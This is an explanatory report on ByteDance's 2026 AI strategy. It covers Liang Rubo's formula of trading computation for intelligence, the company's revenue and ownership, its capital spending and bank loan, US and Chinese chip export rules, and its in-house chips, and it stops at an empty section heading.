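# ByteDance's 2026 strategy of trading computation for intelligence

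## ByteDance, Liang Rubo and the company's late start in AI

ByteDance is a private Chinese technology company based in Beijing. It owns the short-video app Douyin, its international counterpart TikTok and the news app Toutiao, and it earns most of its money from advertising and e-commerce. Since 2023 it has also built generative AI models and sold products that run on them. In January 2026 its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the company's approach to AI is to trade computation for intelligence. ByteDance's ability to do this depends on the income from its older businesses, the few people who control it, and how far behind its rivals it started.

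### Businesses, owners and accounts

Zhang Yiming and Liang, who were college roommates, led the team that founded ByteDance in 2012. Toutiao came out that August, Douyin in September 2016 and TikTok about a year later, according to the company's *Our Mission* page. In November 2017 ByteDance bought the lip-syncing app Musical.ly and then merged it into TikTok. All of these apps depend on recommendation software, which chooses each user's next item based on what that user has watched or read before. The company has since added the video editor CapCut, the workplace software Feishu (Lark abroad), the reading app Fanqie, and shops inside both Douyin and TikTok.

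The most recent revenue figures come from three people with knowledge of the results, who spoke to the US technology news outlet The Information. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* relayed the figures for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in September 2026. By their account, ByteDance took in about $200 billion in 2025, 29% more than the year before, and about $120 billion in the first half of 2026. Douyin was still the largest source, but more than 30% of the half-year's revenue came from outside China, mostly from TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) attributes much of the growth to TikTok's international advertising and e-commerce.

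虎嗅网's commentary *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026) lists ByteDance's three main sources of revenue within China as advertising, e-commerce and local services, such as restaurant deals. It estimates that all three were growing more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. The e-commerce business is nonetheless very large. People bought goods worth nearly 3.5 trillion yuan through Douyin in 2024, according to a report from a staff meeting in *ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025). ByteDance keeps only part of that sum.

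The long American dispute over TikTok changed this less than one might expect. In January 2026 TikTok set up a joint venture to oversee the app in the United States, and ByteDance kept 19.9% of it. But ByteDance still wholly owns the companies that run e-commerce, advertising and marketing there, which Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* describes as the platform's main source of revenue.

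Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and Liang succeeded him, but Zhang still controls the company. An organisation chart that The Information last updated in March 2025 lists Liang as chief executive and chair, alongside four outside directors: Arthur Dantchik of Susquehanna, William Ford of General Atlantic, the French entrepreneur Xavier Niel and Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. Zhang has no executive title or board seat. His control comes from super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones and let him outvote investors who together own more of the company. Fortune (2024) published the ownership figures from ByteDance's 2024 lawsuit against the US government, which put Zhang's stake at 21%, global institutions' at 58% and employees' at 21%.

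Zhang still works on strategy at the company, according to Oman Observer's *Who owns TikTok in the US now?*, and he has used his position to settle questions about AI. In July 2026, according to 董, he told an internal meeting that ByteDance would not train its models on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation, even if it temporarily fell behind domestic rivals.

Because ByteDance is privately owned, outsiders also know little about its finances and ownership. The company does not disclose its financial results, according to Fortune, which relied on media reports for its revenue. There is also no public list of all its shareholders, according to The Wire China's *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (2020). Most published figures come from unnamed people, such as those in Arab News' *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over $330 billion as revenue grows*, who were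 not authorised to discuss them. The company's value can only be estimated, because its shares do not trade on an exchange. In August 2025, ByteDance valued itself at more than $330 billion for an employee share buyback. About a year later CapLight, a firm that tracks private share trades, put the value at $630 billion.

A few subsidiaries have to file accounts. A British unit's accounts show that TikTok's 2025 revenue in Britain, the rest of Europe and Latin America was $9.1 billion, according to 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), which cites Forbes. The same article puts ByteDance's total 2025 revenue at $186 billion, while The Information's sources said about $200 billion. The difference is larger than the British unit's entire revenue, and no published accounts can settle it, so a ByteDance figure is of little use without its source and date.

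### From a phone to a chip and back

ByteDance's AI assistant is called Doubao in China and Dola abroad. If a user in Chengdu asks it what she can cook with two eggs and a tomato, her phone does almost none of the computing. It sends the question to a data centre, a building full of servers, where software splits the text into tokens, the small pieces of data that the model can read or write. A token of text is often a word or part of a word. Pictures and video are also split into tokens.

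Each token has a number, and the server passes these numbers to the model. The model is an enormous collection of numbers, called parameters, stored in the memory of specialised chips. The chips multiply and add to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The answer reaches the phone piece by piece as the chips produce it, so it seems to type itself out.

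Running a finished model in this way is called inference. By a common rule of thumb, it takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A hypothetical model that uses 20 billion parameters at a time would need about 40 billion operations per token, or 12 trillion for a 300-token recipe. Generating one recipe costs next to nothing, but ByteDance has to pay for inference every day on a far larger scale. Its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day in early 2026, compared with roughly 43 trillion for Google the previous October, according to AFP's *All-in on AI* (2026).

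Before any of this, engineers train the model by running it over a vast body of text, comparing its prediction of each token with the actual one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. A company pays for training each time it builds a model and for inference each time someone asks a question, so a popular assistant can become expensive to run even if its model was cheap to build. Compute is the processing capacity that training and inference both use and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it.

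Money spent on chips and data centres is capital spending, which, unlike spending on wages or electricity, lowers profit gradually through depreciation. If ByteDance pays 5 million yuan upfront for a server it expects to use for five years, its cash falls by 5 million yuan immediately, but its profit falls by only 1 million yuan a year. This difference matters when judging whether AI spending explains a sudden fall in ByteDance's profit.

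A company that runs an app can rent another company's AI model, sending it users' questions over the internet and usually paying by the token. This is called model-as-a-service, or MaaS. ByteDance sells this service through Volcano Engine, its cloud business, which KrASIA describes as a latecomer to China's cloud market that has relied on AI for growth. AFP reported that ideaFlow, a platform for generating interactive content, is a heavy user of ByteDance's models.

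In a February 2026 talk, Youjie Li, who works on infrastructure at ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, divided the company's AI work into three layers. Apps such as Doubao are at the top, models such as Seed 2.0 (for language) and Seedance (for video) are in the middle, and the infrastructure for training is at the bottom.

### Late to generative AI

ByteDance had relied on machine learning since Toutiao, but it was slow to take up generative AI. In early 2024, the company's WeChat account posted excerpts from a speech in which its chief executive, Liang Rubo, criticized employees for this. According to *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (Lim, 2024), Liang complained that they were "not sensitive enough to external changes" and had begun to talk about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, only in 2023. He warned that inefficiency and a lack of speed would make ByteDance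 a "mediocre organization". His example was a task that staff first estimated at 1,000 man-days, which a thorough review cut to 15.

The complaint about ChatGPT is weak if taken literally, because OpenAI released the chatbot at the very end of 2022 and hardly anyone could have discussed it much before 2023. Liang made a stronger case a year later. According to Lv, he told a company-wide meeting on 13 February 2025 that the leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021, while ByteDance first discussed models such as OpenAI's GPT, the family behind ChatGPT, in its half-yearly technical review in 2023. By that account, ByteDance was two to five years late.

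Liang was trying to motivate his staff and may have exaggerated. Lim notes that the chief executive of Tencent, another Chinese internet group, scolded his own staff in the same week. According to AFP, Liang gave a kinder account in January 2026, saying ByteDance had believed since ChatGPT's debut that the technology would matter more than web search. The two accounts are compatible if the company quickly saw the chatbot's importance but had ignored the research that led to it.

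ByteDance moved quickly once it started. It launched Doubao in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and in the second half of that year it formed a division called Flow to build AI applications. Its haste led to trouble with OpenAI. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance was using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot, in breach of OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI suspended its account. ByteDance said it had a licence to use the technology outside China and had deleted ChatGPT's output from its training data by about the middle of 2023.

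By the last quarter of 2024 Doubao had more daily users than any other assistant in China, but ByteDance was late again, this time with reasoning models. These work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The steps are made of tokens, so a reasoning model needs more inference for the same question. OpenAI had released one in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, released its own, R1, and within weeks DeepSeek's app had overtaken Doubao. Liang told the February meeting that ByteDance had recognised the shift but responded too slowly, and that it could have reached similar results earlier. He said that in 2025 the company would pursue the upper limits of intelligence and stop chasing daily users for any one product.

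That same month ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui to lead foundational research at Seed. Wu had spent 17 years at Google, where he was a vice president and a key researcher on its Gemini models, and he reported directly to Liang, according to The Information. (Liang took over as head of Seed in December 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division*.) Doubao recovered its lead in China during the year. It had 227 million monthly users by December 2025, according to Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026), which attributes part of the success to the traffic ByteDance could send it from Douyin.

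At a staff meeting in January 2026, Liang put ByteDance's foundation models, the general-purpose models on which its products run, in the top tier within China, according to Sun's *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (2026). That is a modest claim, since several domestic rivals could share that tier and foreign companies could rank higher. By August he was telling staff that the language models had fallen further behind the leading overseas ones, Caixin reported in *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). He rated the image and video models higher, among the leaders internationally. He said Doubao had grown quickly and become better to use but still trailed the best assistants in the world.

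## What Liang said in 2026 and the argument behind it

Liang set out ByteDance's AI plan for the year at an all-staff meeting on 29 January 2026. The company released extracts that day through an official account called Byte Style, according to GMT8 Press's *ByteDance CEO Zhang Yiming* (2026). That article reads like a machine translation, and its details are unreliable. It attributes the speech to Zhang and calls the Doubao/Dola assistant a "Douyin Assistant". Sun's account is the fullest, but it is in English and mostly paraphrase, so some of Liang's exact words are uncertain.

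### The January speech

Liang chose 勇攀高峰 as the company's keyword for 2026. It literally means "bravely climb the high peak", though Sun translates it as "Scaling New Heights". Liang used "peak" to mean a change in computing big enough to lift a few companies far above the rest. He said Microsoft, Google and Apple had each climbed one, in the eras of the PC, the web and the mobile phone. 证券时报's *时隔四年，字节跳动CEO梁汝波再发全员信* quotes him as saying that AI offers many important opportunities and that ByteDance should go after the most important of them. He said the short-term peak was the Doubao/Dola assistant.

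This goal is surprisingly narrow, since Liang had told staff in February 2025 that the company would stop chasing daily users for any one product. But in the published accounts of the January speech, he said the most important task was to bring ByteDance's models to the front of the industry, and he did not ask for more users. He wanted the assistant to connect the company's existing services, so that a user might ask Doubao for a restaurant and book a table through Douyin without switching apps.

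Liang also argued for selling models to other companies, saying that ByteDance's models would become well-rounded only if the company did well with both consumers and businesses. This business, called model-as-a-service, had been Volcano Engine's fastest-growing over the previous year. Consumers and businesses make different demands, since a company that has a model write its software needs code that runs, while someone who asks for a recipe will forgive a small mistake.

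### Equal to the PC and the web, or bigger?

According to Sun, Liang said in January that AI was "at least on par with" the PC and internet eras in significance. He also said that each peak is higher than the last. Together the remarks imply that AI is more significant than either earlier era, but Liang did not draw that conclusion in Sun's account.

In June he kept to the cautious version of the comparison and added mobile to it. 财闻's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：收缩业务宽度，全面聚焦AI* (2026) gives his phrase as 至少不亚于, "at least no less than". 王 (2026), in *梁汝波：字节跳动2026年将“攀登AI高峰*, paraphrases the same speech with 堪比, "comparable to".

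By 15 September Liang was no longer cautious. He told an audience at an event for the workplace software Lark that the AI peak far exceeded the previous three peaks in IT, according to 财联社's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：过去50年IT领域共出现四次发展高峰* (2026). 吴 (2026), in *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后 将加大企业市场投入*, quotes him as saying that it "will be a lot higher" (会高很多).

Liang may have changed his mind for good reason. He had told staff in August that AI was progressing faster in workplace tasks than he had expected. But he was also promoting software to corporate customers in September, and talk of a bigger peak helps sell it. He doesn't explain in any of these reports whether he measures a peak's height by users, revenue or profit. AI could easily exceed mobile on one of these measures and fall short on another.

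### The formula, word by word

Liang's formula in Chinese is 通过计算换智能，通过智能提升创造力和体验. A literal translation is "through computation, exchange for intelligence; through intelligence, raise creativity and experience".

The verb 换 is the everyday word for swapping one thing for another. 计算 means computation, the work that machines do, while the Chinese word for compute is 算力. So the first half of the formula is literally about getting intelligence from computation, not about buying hardware, although in practice ByteDance needs hardware to do the computation.

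The second half follows ByteDance's mission, 激发创造，丰富生活, which the company translates as "inspire creativity, enrich life". Creativity matches the first part of the mission, and experience matches the second more loosely.

Sun quotes only the phrase "trading computation for intelligence" from the January speech and paraphrases the rest. 证券时报 quotes the complete Chinese sentence from an email that Liang sent to staff on 29 June.

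Liang presented the formula as a long-standing practice at ByteDance. He said that when the company began working on recommendations, every user saw a different feed at each refresh. This used a lot of computing, but the company continued because it gave users a better experience. In his account, ByteDance has always been willing to devote computing to its users, and advances in AI have increased what it can get in return.

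### Four premises and a conclusion

Liang did not set out his case as a formal argument, but Sun's account contains the parts of one:

1. A major opportunity in computing comes every 15 to 20 years, and AI is the current one.
2. Few companies get the chance to take part, and those that climbed the previous peak often have a better chance at the next.
3. The window for reaching the top is getting shorter. Competition in PCs lasted more than a decade, but by 2011, four years after the iPhone's launch, the iPhone and Android had clearly won mobile.
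4. Computing keeps getting cheaper and more powerful, so a company can use more of it to improve each user's experience.
5. Therefore ByteDance should concentrate on AI now.

The dates in the first premise are roughly right. Apple released the Apple II in 1977, the Mosaic browser opened the web to ordinary users in 1993, the iPhone arrived in 2007 and ChatGPT in 2022. The gaps are 16, 14 and 15 years. If the PC era began with IBM's machine in 1981, the first gap is 12 years.

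Three gaps are too few to establish a pattern, though, and peaks are much easier to identify afterwards. ByteDance bought Pico, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, in 2021, when many technology companies thought such devices would be the next big platform. It cut the business back two years later. The case that AI is a real peak has to rest on what people do with AI, and the timing of earlier peaks adds little to it. The long gaps do make failure more serious, because a company that misses AI might wait 15 years for another chance. Liang made this point in September, when he said that peaks do not come often and that ByteDance therefore had to climb this one.

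History gives weaker support to the idea that past winners have an advantage. Liang cited Apple, which started in PCs, and Google, which started on the web. Both succeeded in mobile, and he considered both, especially Google, well placed in AI. But he chose companies that had made the transition successfully, and other past winners had not. Microsoft, which he also named as a PC-era winner, bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off about $7.6 billion on it the following year. Nokia had led the phone market before the iPhone. Yahoo had one of the most popular sites on the early web but never found a comparable place on phones.

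ByteDance is also a counterexample. It started in 2012 with no earlier success to build on and became one of the biggest winners of the mobile era, while Baidu, which had led Chinese web search, lost ground.

Earlier winners have a mixed record in AI so far. Google's models are among the world's best, and ByteDance could send Douyin's users to Doubao. But by Liang's own account, start-ups saw the importance of large language models before ByteDance did. The Information described his takeover of Seed in December 2026 as part of an effort to catch up with Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, Chinese companies founded only in 2023. Past success seems to give a company money, engineers and users, which help once it has decided to compete, but it does not seem to help the company notice the next change. Liang's claim is defensible mainly because he said only that earlier winners "often" have a greater opportunity.

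He gave a better example in September, saying that Microsoft's office software had done well through three technological shifts and that its market position had proved even more secure than that of the company's operating system. 吴 lists the products as Office, Office 365 and Teams. So a company can lose the contest for a new platform and still keep a strong application on it. That is encouraging for Lark and perhaps for Douyin, but it is no reason to expect ByteDance to build the best model.

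The shortening window is the hardest premise to reconcile with ByteDance's own history. Liang was right that two operating systems had taken control of mobile by about 2011, but new companies could still succeed with applications that ran on them. ByteDance released Toutiao, Douyin and TikTok after the date at which Liang considered the mobile contest decided. The web, which his two examples leave out, also stayed open to new companies for a long time. Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004.

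If the AI contest resembles the one between phone operating systems, ByteDance is in trouble, because four years from ChatGPT's release is the end of 2026. Yet in November Zhang told the company's AI staff that ByteDance would catch up with the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to 每经网's *梁汝波亲自挂帅大模型* (2026). He also said that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes sense only if the window stays open for at least seven years. The two men could both be right if the window for winning users is short and the one for building the best models is long. But it is doubtful that the window for winning users is short, since Doubao lost its lead among Chinese assistants within weeks in early 2025 and regained it the same year.

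The last premise, that computing gets cheaper, is sound over the long run. Liang based it on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law doesn't describe prices, and a company that cannot freely buy the best chips may not get the full benefit of higher transistor counts or lower prices. Still, if the cost of a calculation halves, ByteDance can do twice as many for each user without spending more.

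In practice, its use of AI has grown far faster than that. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said in June 2026 that Doubao models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day, more than ten times as many as a year earlier, according to 证券时报. Even if the cost per token had halved over that year, the total cost would have risen more than fivefold. Cheaper computing can lead to a larger bill because it makes trading computation for intelligence more attractive.

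### Does it follow, and how much should ByteDance spend?

The premises make a reasonable case for concentrating on AI, but they don't prove it. If the opportunity is large and rare, ByteDance has a fair chance at it, and delay would set the company back, then AI deserves a high priority. But Liang must also assume that the company's money and attention would do more good in AI than in its other businesses, and that starting early works better than waiting and copying others. The second assumption is not obvious, since rivals often match a new technique within months.

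A simpler, defensive argument, which Sun's account of the speech does not include, does not depend on peaks. If people start asking an assistant what to watch and where to shop, they may open Douyin less often, and ByteDance would need a good assistant just to protect its current income. This argument would hold even if AI turned out to be less important than the web.

Neither argument leads to a particular level of spending. Suppose winning in AI would be worth 1 trillion yuan to ByteDance. Spending another 10 billion yuan makes sense if it raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, which is worth 20 billion, but not if it raises the chance by only half a point, which is worth 5 billion. Liang's premises support a large prize and a decent chance of winning it, but they have no bearing on how much each additional yuan improves that chance, and a budget depends on that. The formula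 has the same gap, since it doesn't include a rate of exchange between computation and intelligence.

Liang's speech is a poor explanation for the fall in 2025 profit that newspapers reported in April. He gave it after the year had ended, and a company could agree with all of it and still spend half or twice as much as ByteDance.

凤凰网 reported that at the staff meeting in August, ByteDance said it saw great potential in the market for large models and was not worried about the economic return, but that "revenue is still important".

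### How the formula grew during the year

Liang made his case publicly on 23 June, in a video address to Volcano Engine's Force conference. Reports of the address quote his remark about the peak but not the formula. His main new point was that ByteDance had been narrowing its range of businesses for several years to concentrate on AI, and within AI on the ability of its models. He also said MaaS was becoming a basic business of the company, in which its investment would be "long-term and firm", according to 快科技's *字节跳动梁汝波：攀登AI高峰是字节当下最重要的事情* (2026). 财闻 reports him saying that serving MaaS customers well would be an important sign that ByteDance had truly built good models.

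Six days later, in an email to staff on 29 June, Liang made the formula part of the company's written culture. He said that the mission had not changed, but that ByteDance had previously failed to stress its method, which was the same in the AI era as in the era of recommendations. He had already connected the formula with the mission in January, so only its place in the written culture was new. The email also grouped the company's thinking on management under four headings, the first of which was how to set business strategy.

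Liang explained the strategy principles on 6 August, at the second all-staff meeting of the year. They are 高度优先，粗主干，优化长期, or "high priority, thick trunk, optimise for the long term". 钛媒体's *字节年内二开全员会* (2026) gives his definitions:

- **High priority** means creating additional value for society, by doing things that ByteDance can do better than others. The Chinese 高度 also means "height", and "height first" is closer to this definition than the usual sense of "urgent".
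- **Thick trunk** means concentrating on a few especially important and closely related things. A trunk business is large in itself and also helps others to grow, as Douyin has done for e-commerce and local services. Liang hoped that Doubao would become one too.
- **Optimise for the long term** means putting users and social value at the centre and not wavering over short-term fluctuations. In AI, Liang said, it meant believing in AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and continuing to develop models in-house.

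The first and third principles can conflict. ByteDance's video models met the standard of doing things better than others, but its lagging language models are harder to defend on that basis. Liang justified continuing with them by appealing to the long term. He may well be right, since a company that dropped every project in which it trailed would never catch up in anything. But he gave no date or result that would show his patience was a mistake, and without one the principle could be used to excuse almost any failure.

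Liang rejected an outside report that ByteDance was building its own models only because of external pressure. He called it guesswork and said the real reason was that he wanted the team to delay gratification and lay solid technical foundations. Zhang had similarly said at a recent internal meeting that ByteDance should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals, according to 每经网's *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026).

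At the August meeting, Liang also widened the formula's scope. He divided ByteDance's core business into AI, information platforms (such as Douyin and TikTok) and transaction services (such as e-commerce), and said that all three traded computation for intelligence. This is plausible for a shop inside a video app, where software decides which products each customer sees. But a formula that fits nearly everything ByteDance does is less useful for choosing between projects.

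At the Lark event on 15 September, Liang said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had become usable at the end of 2025. He said they would be valuable only when closely combined with good models and with the place where people work together. According to 吴, Liang intended Doubao to supply the intelligence, Lark to hold a company's documents and tools, and Volcano Engine to provide models and computing to customers that want to build their own agents. Liang also promised to put more resources into the enterprise market, again without giving a figure, according to Yicai's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*.

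In a letter to staff on 8 December announcing a reorganisation, Liang added scale and efficiency to the formula. According to what 凤凰网 presented as the full text, he wrote that the information platforms, Doubao and MaaS were all fundamentally doing the same thing, using "larger-scale, more efficient computation" to obtain stronger intelligence. He wrote that each increase in the scale and efficiency of computation gives a business the chance of a new breakthrough, from recommendation to conversation and from office work to scientific research.

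This claim is bolder than the one he made in January, when he said that ByteDance could exchange computation for intelligence. He now expected further gains each time the company increased the amount of computation or used it more efficiently. ByteDance could therefore follow the formula by buying more chips or by getting more intelligence out of the chips it had.

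## From money to compute: budgets, chips and data centres

ByteDance funds its compute with profits and loans, buys or rents chips and data centres, and then keeps the machines as busy as it can. Problems at each stage can reduce the compute it gets. Higher prices reduce what its budget buys, export controls can force it to use weaker chips, and even the best chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

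### From 160 billion yuan to $70 billion

The figures for ByteDance's capital spending come from analysts and unnamed people. Around the start of 2025, analysts at the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities expected the company to double its capital spending that year to 160 billion yuan, including 90 billion for computing power, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. The closest available figure for actual spending in 2025 is about 150 billion yuan, or roughly $21 billion. The Financial Times got it from two people familiar with the company's plans, and SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* relayed it on 23 December 2025.

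The same two people gave the first figure for 2026, a plan to spend 160 billion yuan, including about 85 billion on AI processors. Total spending would have risen by only 7%.

By 9 May 2026, ByteDance's 2026 capital spending plan had grown to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), according to two people who spoke to the South China Morning Post. One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and to the rising price of memory chips (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). The part of the increase that covers higher memory prices buys no additional compute.

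Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), published on 27 May, cited people who said the company was discussing spending up to $70 billion that year. That is about 470 billion yuan, more than double the earlier figure. The two May reports don't strictly conflict, because "more than" 200 billion yuan is a minimum and "as much as" $70 billion is a maximum, but the gap between them is $40 billion, nearly twice what ByteDance reportedly spent in all of 2025.

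Bloomberg's report also casts some doubt on the 2025 figure of $21 billion. Bloomberg described $70 billion as more than double the previous year's spending, but it is more than triple $21 billion. Its sources may have used a higher figure for 2025, perhaps close to $35 billion, or they may have counted spending that the Financial Times left out.

In August ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion. It had also discussed $100 billion for 2027, if economic and business conditions stayed good, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), which relayed another Bloomberg report. The latest figure is from 12 November, when 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) cited people who said a plan to invest up to $70 billion was a core part of the company's AI strategy, but did not specify the period it covered. The $70 billion is therefore the upper limit of a plan, and no source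 has reported how much ByteDance has spent in 2026.

### Profits, a sale and a bank loan

Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance would cover much of this spending from the roughly $50 billion of profit it earned in 2025, mainly from its older advertising and e-commerce businesses. Other reports give very different profit figures for 2025. In the first half of 2026, its net profit fell by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, to $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

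If the second half was similar, ByteDance would earn about $40 billion in 2026, which is $30 billion less than the top of its budget. The shortfall in cash would be smaller, because depreciation on older chips lowers profit without using cash.

Banks were willing to lend the rest. ByteDance began preliminary talks in June 2026 about borrowing $20 billion, and by 19 August lenders had offered more than $30 billion. The company then raised the loan to $29.6 billion, according to 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026). Only SoftBank had arranged a larger dollar loan in Asia that year. On 4 September the banks were still confirming their shares and ByteDance had not signed the agreement, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026).

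The terms are good for ByteDance. The loan lasts three years, extendable to five, which is about as long as a company might expect to use an AI server. Interest starts at 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars, compared with 0.85 points on ByteDance's previous offshore loan. If SOFR were 3.5%, the interest would come to about $1.2 billion a year, which a company earning $40 billion can easily afford.

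ByteDance raised another $6 billion by selling the game studio Moonton, 丁 reports. If the second half of the year matches the first, ByteDance would bring in about $76 billion including the sale and the loan, slightly more than the top of the budget. But it also has other expenses, such as buying back employees' shares. The loan is for "general corporate purposes", so the company does not have to spend it on AI. It used part of its last big loan, $10.8 billion in 2024, to refinance an older debt.

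### What $10 billion buys

The amount of compute ByteDance gets depends on three numbers:

compute = budget ÷ all-in cost per chip × usable performance per chip

The all-in cost of an AI chip includes the chip itself and its share of the server, memory, network, building and power equipment. Nvidia's H200, which is no longer the American company's best AI chip, would have cost ByteDance about $20,000, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. In the first plan for 2026, AI processors took up slightly more than half the budget. A reasonable all-in cost is therefore $40,000 per H200, so $10 billion buys 250,000 of them.

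An H200 can perform at most about 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice it performs fewer because it waits for data from memory and other chips. If ByteDance achieves 40% of the maximum, 250,000 chips perform about 100 billion billion useful operations a second.

That is enough for the hypothetical 20-billion-parameter model, which needs 40 billion operations per token, to process about 216 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance's models were handling 180 trillion a day in June 2026. The real capacity for inference would be much lower, because chips generating answers spend much of their time reading the model's parameters from memory, and people ask fewer questions at night.

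If ByteDance cannot get H200s, it might have to use a chip with only 40% of the H200's usable performance. The table shows how much compute $10 billion would then buy, assuming everything around each chip still costs $20,000.

| Chip | Chip price | All-in cost | Number of chips | Compute, in H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Weaker chip at the same price | $20,000 | $40,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
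| Weaker chip at $12,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | 312,500 | 125,000 |
| Weaker chip for free | $0 | $20,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |

A 40% discount on the weaker chip makes up for little of its lower performance, because ByteDance still has to pay for the server, network and building. Even if the chips were free, $10 billion would buy less compute than it would with H200s. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a weaker chip may also need less power and a cheaper server. But the cost of the server, network and building explains why ByteDance would want Nvidia's chips even if Chinese ones were much cheaper.

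### Nvidia chips need two governments' approval

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. The Commerce Department adopted the new policy on 15 January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the new rule, officials consider licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

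Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The seller must also list any remote users in China and several other countries.

Even with an American licence, Chinese companies cannot import Nvidia's H200 chips if their own government blocks the purchase. According to Feng, the government had still not allowed these imports in May 2026. Officials want companies to buy more domestic semiconductors and are protecting a young chip industry that could lose customers to Nvidia.

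ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could get the H200, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report that Rajan relayed for Reuters. That would pay for about 700,000 chips at $20,000 each. The Financial Times figures in The Standard's article put ByteDance's purchase at only 20,000 chips, for a total of $400 million. The smaller number may refer to a first order. Neither purchase could go ahead in China without approval from both governments.

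### Chinese chips and ByteDance's own

ByteDance could not rely on Nvidia, so it gave Chinese chips a larger share of its 2026 budget, though Feng's sources did not say how large. Huawei is the best-known Chinese supplier, but analysts also expected some second-tier chipmakers to benefit, Iluvatar CoreX most of all (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*).

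Training on these chips is harder than running a finished model on them. Thousands of chips must exchange results continually during training, and engineers have to rewrite much of the software they developed for Nvidia's hardware. ByteDance has now done this at least once. Seed pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). (Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training.)

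ByteDance described this as groundwork for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese processors. It did not disclose how many chips it used or how much longer the training took than it would have on Nvidia chips, so the result proves only that such training is possible. Analysts at the Chinese broker Citic Securities expect domestic chips to meet the needs of more large models in 2027.

ByteDance also designs its own chips. Its chip unit had about 1,000 staff at the end of 2025 and had made progress on a processor that matched Nvidia's H20 at a lower cost, according to The American Bazaar. The project had reached tape-out, when engineers send a finished design to a factory, but a chip can still fail after that. Matching the H20 is also a modest goal, because Nvidia weakened that chip to comply with US export rules and it performs only about 15% as many operations a second as the H200.

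But the H20 is much better at inference than this suggests. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory, and the H20 reads its memory about 80% as fast as the H200. A chip like it would be a sensible choice for answering Doubao's users, though a poor one for training a large model. If ByteDance could move its inference onto such chips, it could keep its H200-class chips for training.

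ByteDance also expects to have a new CPU in early 2027. A CPU is a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software and supplies AI chips with work. The American chipmaker Qualcomm is helping ByteDance develop the new one faster and secure production capacity, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026).

Designing its own chip doesn't free ByteDance from US rules, because the company still needs a factory to make the chip. In November 2026 the Commerce Department made it harder for factories and packaging firms to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the strictest controls. The ways they can show this now depend partly on where the designer's parent company has its headquarters, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is a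 problem for ByteDance, which is based in Beijing, if it wants to use a leading factory outside China.

### Leased buildings and rented chips

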